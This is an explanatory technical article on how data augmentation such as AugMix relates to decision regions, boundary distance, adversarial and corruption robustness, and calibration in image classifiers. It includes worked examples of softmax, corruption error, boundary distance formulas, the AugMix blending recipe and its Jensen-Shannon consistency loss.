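# Data augmentation such as AugMix and its effect on decision regions, robustness and confidence in image classifiers

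## Image classifiers, their confidence and their decision regions

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, trained by adjusting their parameters until their outputs match the labels people gave to a large set of example images. Data augmentation means randomly altering those images during training, for instance by flipping, cropping or rotating them, while keeping their labels. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) proposed *AugMix*, an augmentation method that blends several randomly altered versions of an image into one and penalises the network when its predictions for the blends differ from its prediction for the original. They designed it to help classifiers handle degraded images and report more reliable probabilities.

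### From pixels to a label and a confidence

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for the red, green and blue value of each pixel. The network turns such a list x into one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. The label F(x) is the class with the largest logit. To read the logits as probabilities, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

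pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits in the second column below.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Logit, doubled | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.0 | 0.844 | 6.0 | 0.980 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.114 | 2.0 | 0.018 |
| frog | 0.0 | 0.042 | 0.0 | 0.002 |

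The label is "cat", with 84% confidence. The logit margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits, is 2. The confidence also depends on the other logits. In a ten-class problem with the same margin, it would be only 45% if all nine other logits were 2 below the largest.

In the right half of the table, doubling every logit raises the confidence to 98% without changing the label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that multiplying all logits by any positive constant does not change the classifier's decision on any possible input. Confidence can therefore rise on every input while all the labels stay the same.

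### Decision regions

Since an image is a list of numbers, it is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a classifier divides that space among its labels. Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification*, define the decision region of class i as

Mᵢ = {x : F(x) = i},

the set of all inputs that receive label i. Most members of this set look like nothing at all, because the classifier also labels random static. A region may consist of several separate pieces. The local decision region of an image is the connected piece that contains it. Schwinn and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-dimensional example in which one misclassified point sits on a small island of the wrong class, surrounded by the territory of the right one.

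It is less clear how often real networks produce such islands. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths within a region between pairs of inputs with the same label. Their algorithm tries the straight line first. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm moves the midpoint back inside and repeats the procedure on each half. They ran it on 3,000 pairs with CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. In a third of the pairs, one input was an ordinary image of the class and the other was an image of another class that they had altered slightly until the network gave it the same label. The algorithm found a path for every pair.

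Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, went further and tested whether the regions have holes. They drew closed loops through four images with the same label and tried to fill each loop with a surface on which the label never changes. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet classifiers, at a resolution of half a grey level per pixel. Both studies check labels only at sampled points and start from particular images, so they would miss a tiny, disconnected part of a region that contained none of those images.

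If these findings hold generally, the local decision region of an ordinary photograph may be roughly the whole region of its class. The size of that region is then a poor guide to how easily the label changes, because an image can belong to an enormous connected region and still lie very close to its edge. Swaminathan and Akgün distinguish connectedness, a global property of the region, from the nearness of label-changing inputs, a local one. Fawzi and colleagues measure the local property by the smallest change r for which F(x + r) differs from F(x). The length of r is the boundary distance.

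### Clean and corrupted test images

Researchers test classifiers on clean images, corrupted images and attacked images, and a gain on one kind of test may not carry over to another. Clean images come from the ordinary test set, which the network did not see in training. Most work on augmentation uses the same few collections. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes two sets of 32-by-32 colour images, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. ImageNet holds larger photographs, and researchers commonly use its validation images as the test set. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the size of ImageNet. The last column below lists the highest clean accuracies that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected from public leaderboards.

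| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Best clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 91.00% |

Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is already so high that it leaves little room for improvement, which is one reason to test classifiers under harder conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The types fall into four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C follow the same design. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on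 these corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen before.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so on ImageNet-C the standard score compares each network with AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. For each corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (the network's error rates at the five severities, summed) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed).

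The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually written as a percentage. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50, a widely used network with a clean error of 23.9%. The 76.7 is relative to AlexNet's error and is not the percentage of corrupted images that ResNet-50 got wrong. On the CIFAR versions, Hendrycks and colleagues report the average error rate without dividing by AlexNet's, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

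A network can also lower its mCE just by making fewer mistakes on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version that subtracts the clean error, so it measures how much corruption increases the error. By that measure they found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNet family, although mCE had fallen considerably.

ImageNet-P and its CIFAR counterparts contain short image sequences instead of single corrupted images. An image might brighten slightly from frame toframe, or shift sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs on which the predicted label changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. The mean flip rate is the network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten types of perturbation. These scores don't take the correct label into account, so a network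 that gave every frame the same label would get the best possible score, zero, even if that label were wrong.

### Attacked images

An adversarial attack is designed to fool a particular network, unlike the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The attacker looks for a change δ to an image x that makes the network misclassify x + δ, and a norm budget limits the size of δ. Under the L∞ norm, that size is the largest change to any single value in the image, and under the L2 norm it is the Euclidean length of δ. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the usual budgets of 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for the CIFAR sets, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, moves each value by only about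 2.3 steps, but an attacker may concentrate it on a few pixels.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every change within the budget. If we ignore the requirement that pixel values stay in their valid range, an image counts toward this share when the network labels it correctly and its boundary distance exceeds the budget.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel value and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change to the image now exceeds the allowed limit, PGD brings it back within that limit, then repeats the process. An attack can fail even when a harmful change exists, so the measured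 accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

High confidence can make a network look more robust than it is when robustness is measured with PGD. The gradient of the usual training loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective without changing any of the network's decisions.

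Croce and Hein combined four different attacks into AutoAttack, which has become the standard test. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. For all but two of the more than 50 published models they tested, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Standard attacks, including AutoAttack, can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness on classifiers that make random choices or run an optimisation while predicting, so Croce and colleagues exclude such classifiers from their leaderboard. These classifiers need adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence.

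In the version of adversarial training presented in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), PGD changes each training image within the budget to raise the loss as much as possible. The network learns from these altered images with their original labels, so training minimises an approximate worst-case loss.

The method improves robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model for the 8/255 budget has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. Across the models for that budget, clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of an ordinary network of the same or a closely related design.

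### Calibration

A confidence of 98% is useful only if it means something. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 are correct. To measure the mismatch, Hendrycks and colleagues sort all test predictions by confidence and cut the list into bins of 100. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is then

√( Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · (accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ)² ),

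where nᵢ is the number of predictions in bin i and n the total number.

If a bin's 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.92 and 85 of them are correct, the gap is 0.07 and its square is 0.0049. A test set of 10,000 images has 100 such bins, each with a weight of one hundredth. If every bin were off by 0.07, the RMS calibration error would be 7%. If only this bin were off, the error would be √0.000049, or 0.7%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a related measure, the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps and divides the confidence scale into intervals of equal width. With the same bins, it would be 0.07% if only this bin were off, because it does not give large gaps extra weight.

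Squaring also removes the sign, so a calibration error alone does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence well above its accuracy, whereas Croce and colleagues found the robust models on their leaderboard significantly underconfident. Extra confidence would worsen the calibration of the 110-layer network but might improve that of the robust models. Good calibration also does not imply accuracy. A classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes and reports 10% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

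### The claims made for augmentation

The geometric argument for augmentation is that altered copies of a training image are points around it with the same label, so training on them should push the decision boundary outwards and enlarge the region that contains the image. An image deeper inside its region should then receive a more confident prediction and keep its label when noise, blur or an attacker changes it. Because augmentation acts during training, its benefit should add to that of methods used at prediction time, such as averaging predictions over altered copies of the input or searching its neighbourhood for a class that the network predicts more confidently.

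Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix by measuring error on clean and corrupted images, flip probability and calibration. None of these measures the size of a decision region. Schwinn and colleagues, who developed a search-based method, conclude from earlier work that data augmentation is effective against common corruptions but largely fails to improve robustness to both corruptions and attacks at the same time.

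## What the size of a decision region can mean

The size of a decision region is, literally, its volume. The regions together fill the whole input space, so one can grow only if another shrinks. Training can, however, move the boundaries away from the images people care about. The claim that augmentation enlarges decision regions therefore makes most sense as a claim about the space around particular images.

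| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Boundary distance | Length of the shortest change that alters the label |
| Random-direction distance | Length at which a change in a randomly chosen direction first alters the label |
| Label-keeping share | Share of the points in a ball around the image that receive the image's label |
| Boundary thickness | Length of the stretch, on a line across the boundary, where the predicted class leads its rival by a probability gap between two set values |

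Boundary thickness depends on the probabilities that the network reports. The other measures depend only on its labels.

### The nearest boundary

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The gap between the logits of the predicted class i and a rival class k is then a weighted sum as well, and the boundary between the two classes is the flat surface on which that gap is zero. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give the distance from an image to this surface, which is equivalent to

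distance = (zᵢ − zₖ) / ‖wᵢ − wₖ‖.

The numerator is how far the gap has to fall, and the denominator is how fast it falls as the image moves straight towards the boundary. With several rival classes, the boundary distance is the smallest of these ratios.

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient of the logit margin in place of the weights. This gives a first-order estimate:

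boundary distance ≈ logit margin / ‖gradient of the logit margin‖.

If the margin is 2 and its gradient has length 10, the boundary should be about 0.2 away. This estimate is inaccurate if the gradient changes along the way or if the boundary with another class is closer. An attack avoids this problem by finding an actual label change, but it may miss a shorter one, so it gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

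The answer also depends on the norm. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the general formula for two-class linear classifiers, which divides by the L2 length of the weights to get an L2 distance and by the sum of their absolute values to get an L∞ distance. If the gradient of length 10 is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, its absolute values add up to about 554. The boundary is then 0.2 away in L2 and 2/554 away in L∞, which is less than one grey level per pixel value.

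### Random directions and surrounding balls

An attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary, but random noise almost never does. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r. A step in a random direction brings the image closer by the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest route. In d dimensions, this cosine is typically around 1/√d. A random step must therefore be roughly √d times r long to reach the boundary, which is about 55r for a CIFAR image.

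Fawzi and colleagues prove this relation for linear classifiers and extend it to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough. They also consider an attacker restricted to a random subspace of m dimensions. Within that subspace, the boundary is about √(d/m) times as far away as the nearest boundary point overall, so an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long. They tested this prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the average distances were 4% to 10% longer than predicted.

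*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) directly measured the distance to the decision boundary in classifiers of handwritten digits and Android apps. The boundary was closest in adversarial directions, further away in the direction of an example from another class, and furthest in random directions.

The label-keeping share also looks very favourable in high dimensions. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a ball of radius R around an image that lies at distance r from a flat boundary. They prove that the share of the ball on the far side is at most

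½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR image and a ball ten times as wide as the boundary distance, this is about one point in ten million. Someone testing the image with random noise would probably conclude that its decision region is very large.

To test real networks, Sutton and colleagues trained one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked its test images. For each image they attacked successfully, they drew 2,000 random changes from balls of different sizes. The last column gives the share of these images for which at least one random change changed the network's label, as a median over pairs of classes.

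| Ball radius, relative to the successful attack | Images with any label change |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

The last figure is much higher than a flat boundary would allow, since 2,000 draws at one in ten million would affect only about 0.02% of the images. The boundaries may bend towards the image, and the attack may also have overestimated the distance to them because it searched along a single direction. If the true distance were half as long, the widest ball's radius would be 20 times that distance, and the bound would rise to about 1% of the ball's points. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and balls whose radius was ten times the length of the attack, only 2.5% of the images changed label at all.

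### From errors under noise to boundary distance

For a linear classifier, the error rate under noise exactly determines the distance to the decision boundary. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. They assume that this noise never changes the correct label.

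Let the clean image lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, at distance D. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. A copy ends up on the wrong side when that number exceeds D. The share of misclassified copies is therefore

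μ = 1 − Φ(D/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

In Ford and colleagues' example, σ is 0.1 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The inverse normal of 0.99 is 2.33, so the boundary is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the clean image. Unlike this distance, the length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions, d, and is typically σ√d. That is 0.17 in three dimensions, which is less than the distance to the boundary, but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR image is therefore more than 20 times as far from the clean image as the nearest error.

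The three label-based measures give very different impressions of this one boundary. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.23 away, the distance to it in a random direction is typically around 13, and about 99% of a ball of radius 5.54 keeps the same label.

The formula also shows how little the boundary distance gains from a lower error rate under noise.

| Noisy copies misclassified | Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) | Boundary distance at σ = 0.1 |
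|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance to the boundary. The usual L2 attack budget for CIFAR is 0.5. For the boundary to be farther away than that, a linear classifier would have to misclassify fewer than three in ten million copies at this noise level.

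Ford and colleagues then checked the relation on neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they looked for the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the image's noisy copies, and they used PGD to find the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than its performance under noise implied. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the results do not cover larger distances.

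The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for a boundary of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the copies lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. The median distance from a copy to the nearest error equals this limit when the boundary is flat, and is no greater for any other shape. The limit applies to the noisy copies and does not determine how far the clean image is from an error.

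A network's boundaries can also be further from its images in L∞ distance while more of the noisy surroundings of those images have the wrong label. Ford and colleagues found this in an adversarially trained network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It resisted small L∞ changes much better than an ordinary network, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it was 78.2% accurate, against 96.9% for the ordinary one. They cite earlier evidence that the network had learned to threshold its input, which cancels small changes to a pixel but not large ones.

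### The shape of the boundary around test images

The distance from an image to the nearest error does not determine whether errors are that close in only a few directions or in many. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, investigated this with 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image they searched for the shortest change that altered the predicted label. They then repeated the search, each time requiring the new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. They did this for ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two architectures. The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 versions after changes of a given L2 length along the first and tenth directions.

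| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

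For the ordinary network, the boundary is within 0.25 of almost every image, and for most images it is still that close in the tenth direction. To test between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues also drew random mixtures of them and located the boundary along each. The distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions. They conclude that errors occupy large continuous areas near ordinary images, which contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. Some mixtures met the boundary only at impossible pixel values and were excluded from the distances. All the distances are upper bounds because the search is approximate.

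The boundary must curve to produce this pattern, because any direction at right angles to the shortest route runs parallel to a flat boundary and never meets it. Even if each of the nine rival classes had its own flat boundary, an exact search would find at most nine directions. Ford and colleagues nevertheless found that assuming a flat boundary predicts the effect of noise well.

The two findings are compatible if the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, because noise mostly samples the other directions. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and curved in very few. Paiton and colleagues also measured much stronger curvature in the subspaces their search had found than in random ones.

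Adversarial training moved the boundary further away, as the table shows, and made it flatter. Whether a network was trained adversarially mattered far more than its architecture or its accuracy on clean images. The study did not include networks trained with AugMix or similar methods.

### Why confidence does not measure distance

A classifier's confidence depends on its logit margin, while an image's distance from the decision boundary depends on the margin relative to the length of its gradient. With two classes, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. If a linear classifier has a margin of 2 on some image and a gradient of length 4, doubling all its logits doubles both, which raises the confidence from about 0.88 to 0.98 but leaves the distance at 0.5.

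| | Original | All logits doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 4 |
| Length of the gradient | 4 | 8 |
| Boundary distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The margin and the length of its gradient grow by the same factor, so their ratio, the distance to the boundary, stays the same. The distance can also change while the confidence doesn't. If the gradient had length 2 and the margin stayed at 2, the boundary would be twice as far away and the confidence would still be 0.88.

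A network can be very confident about an image that lies close to an error. Ford and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinarily trained network classified correctly with 99.9995% confidence, yet PGD found an error only 0.12 away. When they moved the image another 0.07 in the same direction, the network was 99% confident in the wrong class. A confidence of 99.9995% requires a logit margin of at least 12.2, so the margin must have fallen by an average of more than 100 per unit of distance on the way to the error.

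Higher confidence on clean images is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a training method has pushed the boundaries outwards, since the method may only have made the logits larger. Within a single network, confidence may still help to rank images by their distance from the boundary if the gradients around them have similar lengths.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, propose a measure that combines distance with probability. Take two inputs, x_r and x_s, to which the network gives the labels i and j. At each point x on the line between them, let g(x) be the probability of class i minus that of class j. The boundary thickness is

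Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ],

where x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s runs along the line, the indicator 1{…} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many pairs. The integral is the share of the line on which the lead of class i is between α and β, and multiplying by the length of the line turns this share into a distance.

Yang and colleagues usually set α to 0 and β to 0.75. They choose x_r at random from the training images and create x_s by attacking x_r towards another class chosen at random. In a two-class problem, a lead of 0.75 means a confidence of 87.5%, so the thickness is the distance over which confidence in the original class falls from 87.5% to 50%.

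For a two-class linear classifier whose margin has a gradient of length G, the boundary thickness at these settings is ln 7 / G, or about 1.95 / G. Doubling the logits in the example reduces the thickness from 0.49 to 0.24 without moving the boundary. Larger logits raise confidence but make the boundary thinner, so a network cannot gain both confidence and thickness from a change in logit scale.

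Thickness equals the ordinary distance from an image to the boundary when x_s is the nearest point on the boundary, α is 0 and β is 1, because the whole line from the image to x_s then counts. The smallest such distance over a data set is its geometric margin.

Yang and colleagues argue that boundary thickness is a more useful measure than distance to the boundary. They adversarially trained a series of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight penalty and other settings. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy, but the average distance to the boundary along the attack direction did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones. Among networks trained without adversarial training, weight decay was associated with thicker boundaries and better accuracy on corrupted images, and mixup even more so.

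These are correlations, and the scale of the logits makes them harder to interpret. Weight decay penalises large weights, which tends to keep the logits small, so some of the extra thickness may come from lower confidence alone. The thickness values are also hard to compare with other distances, because Yang and colleagues measured them on images with rescaled colour values, which makes every length about five times larger.

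### Counting internal regions

*On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) uses "decision region" in a different sense, for a set of inputs that produce the same pattern of positive and negative values in an internal layer of the network. Two images of cats can have the same label and still fall into different regions of this kind. The populated region ratio is the number of regions that contain at least one training image, divided by the number of training images.

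The ratio counts populated regions per training image, so it doesn't measure how wide a region is or how far an image lies from a change of label. Park and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, using batches of 2,048 images for one and 128 for the other. In the layer before the logits, the first network had a ratio of 0.99, or about 49,500 populated regions for 50,000 training images, and the second had a ratio of 0.007, or about 350.

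The network with fewer populated regions withstood attacks better, and across 947 models, those with a lower ratio tended to be more accurate under PGD. The test itself may account for some of this apparent robustness, because Park and colleagues report that some attacks failed with a zero gradient, which stalls PGD.

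## How AugMix and related methods alter training images

AugMix consists of a recipe for altering images and a loss that compares the network's predictions for the altered images. Earlier methods varied images by applying several operations in a row, but Hendrycks and colleagues observed that this can quickly degrade an image until it no longer resembles a real photograph. Their recipe applies short sequences of operations to separate copies of the image and averages the copies.

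### From one image to a blend

After the usual random flip and crop, AugMix turns a training image x into a blend in four steps.

1. Draw three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal α. At the default α = 1, every way of splitting 1 into three shares is equally likely.
2. Build three chains of operations, c₁, c₂ and c₃. Each has one, two or three operations, with equal probability. The operations come at random from a fixed list, and those with an adjustable strength, such as rotation, get a random strength each time.
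3. Apply each chain to its own copy of x and take the weighted average, x_aug = w₁·c₁(x) + w₂·c₂(x) + w₃·c₃(x).
4. Draw m from the distribution Beta(α, α), which at α = 1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original: x_augmix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.

On average, the original image contributes half of the blend and each of the three augmentation chains contributes a sixth. AugMix makes two different blends of each training image, and the network receives both along with the original.

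AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that learns which operations to apply. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, because these may overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They left out noise and blur for the same reason.

PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment* offers a restricted version of AugMix with nine operations. Five move pixels, by rotating the image or by shifting or shearing it along either axis. The other four change colour values. Posterising keeps only the leading binary digits of each value, solarising inverts values above a threshold, autocontrast stretches the values over the full range, and equalising spreads them more evenly across it. A chain of one to three operations can take 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 forms, not counting differences in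 strength.

AugMix's training operations are not completely separate from the changes in the test data. Autocontrast and equalising change an image's contrast, although they are different operations from the contrast corruption in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-P includes sequences of rotations and shifts, which AugMix also uses in training, so its flip rates on those sequences don't measure stability under unfamiliar changes.

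### One pixel through the blend

For example, one colour value of a pixel might be 200 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the weights might come out as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with m = 0.4.

The first chain rotates the image slightly, which brings a neighbouring value of 120 to this position. The second solarises the image with a threshold of 198, so 200 becomes 255 − 200 = 55. The third shifts the image, which brings in a value of 210, and then posterises it to three bits, which reduces it to 192.

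| Version | Value | Share of the blend | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 0.4 | 80.0 |
| Chain 1: rotate | 120 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 36.0 |
| Chain 2: solarise | 55 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 9.9 |
| Chain 3: shift, posterise | 192 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 23.0 |
| Blend | | 1.00 | 148.9 |

The average of the chains alone would have been 114.9, about 85 steps below the original value. Blending in the original reduces the change to 51 steps. In general,

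x_augmix − x = (1 − m)(x_aug − x),

so the last step shortens the change to the whole image by the factor 1 − m, without altering its direction.

A change of 51 steps is more than six times the usual L∞ attack limit of 8/255 for any one value. But an attacker chooses the direction of the change, while in AugMix the direction depends on the random operations and weights. AugMax, a later variant, optimises the mixture to make the blended image harder for the network to classify.

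### The loss

Let p₀ be the network's predicted probabilities for the original image, p₁ and p₂ its predictions for the two blends, and y the correct label. The full loss is

L = −ln p₀(y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂).

The first term is the cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, which AugMix applies only to the original image. The label affects the predictions for the blends only through the second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which penalizes differences among the three predictions.

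To compute the divergence, average the three predictions into M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3 and measure how far each one lies from M:

JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], where KL(p‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Mᵢ).

Suppose there are two classes and the average prediction is M = (0.8, 0.2).

| Image | Prediction | KL from M, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.0367 |
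| First blend | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.0282 |
| Second blend | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 |

The divergence is a third of the sum, about 0.022 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Hendrycks and colleagues interpret it as information about where a sample came from. If someone picks one of the three predictions at random, draws a class from it and reveals only the class, the divergence is the average information the class provides about which prediction they picked. It is zero when the predictions are identical and at most ln 3, or about 1.10, for three predictions, whereas the KL divergence between two predictions has no upper limit.

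The paper's description of the loss gives no value for the weight λ, but the code sets it to 12. Wightman (2020) kept that value when adapting the official code. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which applies the same loss to several network designs, and *AugLoss* (2022) both give 12 as the AugMix setting. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) keeps 12 as the default while learning the strength of the operations during training.

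In the example, the weighted divergence is 12 × 0.0216 = 0.26. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, so the consistency term makes up about 70% of the loss even though all three predictions have the same label. Because the term penalises differences in probability as well as changes of label, it constrains the network more tightly than only requiring each blend to stay inside the decision region.

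The consistency term also doesn't depend on whether the shared prediction is right or confident. Three predictions of (0.5, 0.5) give zero, as do three of (0.99, 0.01), whichever class is correct. Even the full loss can fall when the prediction for the original image becomes less confident. With the predictions for the blends fixed at 0.7 and 0.8, lowering the original's from 0.90 to 0.89 raises the cross-entropy from 0.105 to 0.117 but cuts the weighted divergence from 0.259 to 0.229, so the total falls from 0.365 to 0.345. In real training, all three predictions come from the same network and change together, and the loss can also fall because the predictions for the blends become more confident.

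Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with one blend worked less well than comparing it with two, and that adding a third helped only marginally.

### What each part contributes

To separate the effects of AugMix's parts, Hendrycks and colleagues trained versions of a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, and measured their average error on the corrupted CIFAR images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
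|---|---|---|
| Standard flips and crops | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains, without consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random operations alone lower the error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 17.0%. This is 9.9 of the 15.7 points that AugMix gains, so most of the improvement comes from varied training images, before any blending or consistency loss. On CIFAR-100-C the share is smaller, at 9.7 of 17.4 points.

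On CIFAR-10-C, adding the consistency loss to a single chain lowers the error from 17.0% to 14.7%, and blending without that loss lowers it to 13.1%. Using both lowers it by 5.8 points, slightly less than the 6.2-point sum of the separate gains. On CIFAR-100-C, using both lowers the error by 7.7 points, slightly more than the 6.6-point sum. The two parts therefore appear to improve robustness in largely different ways, although these figures come from a single architecture.

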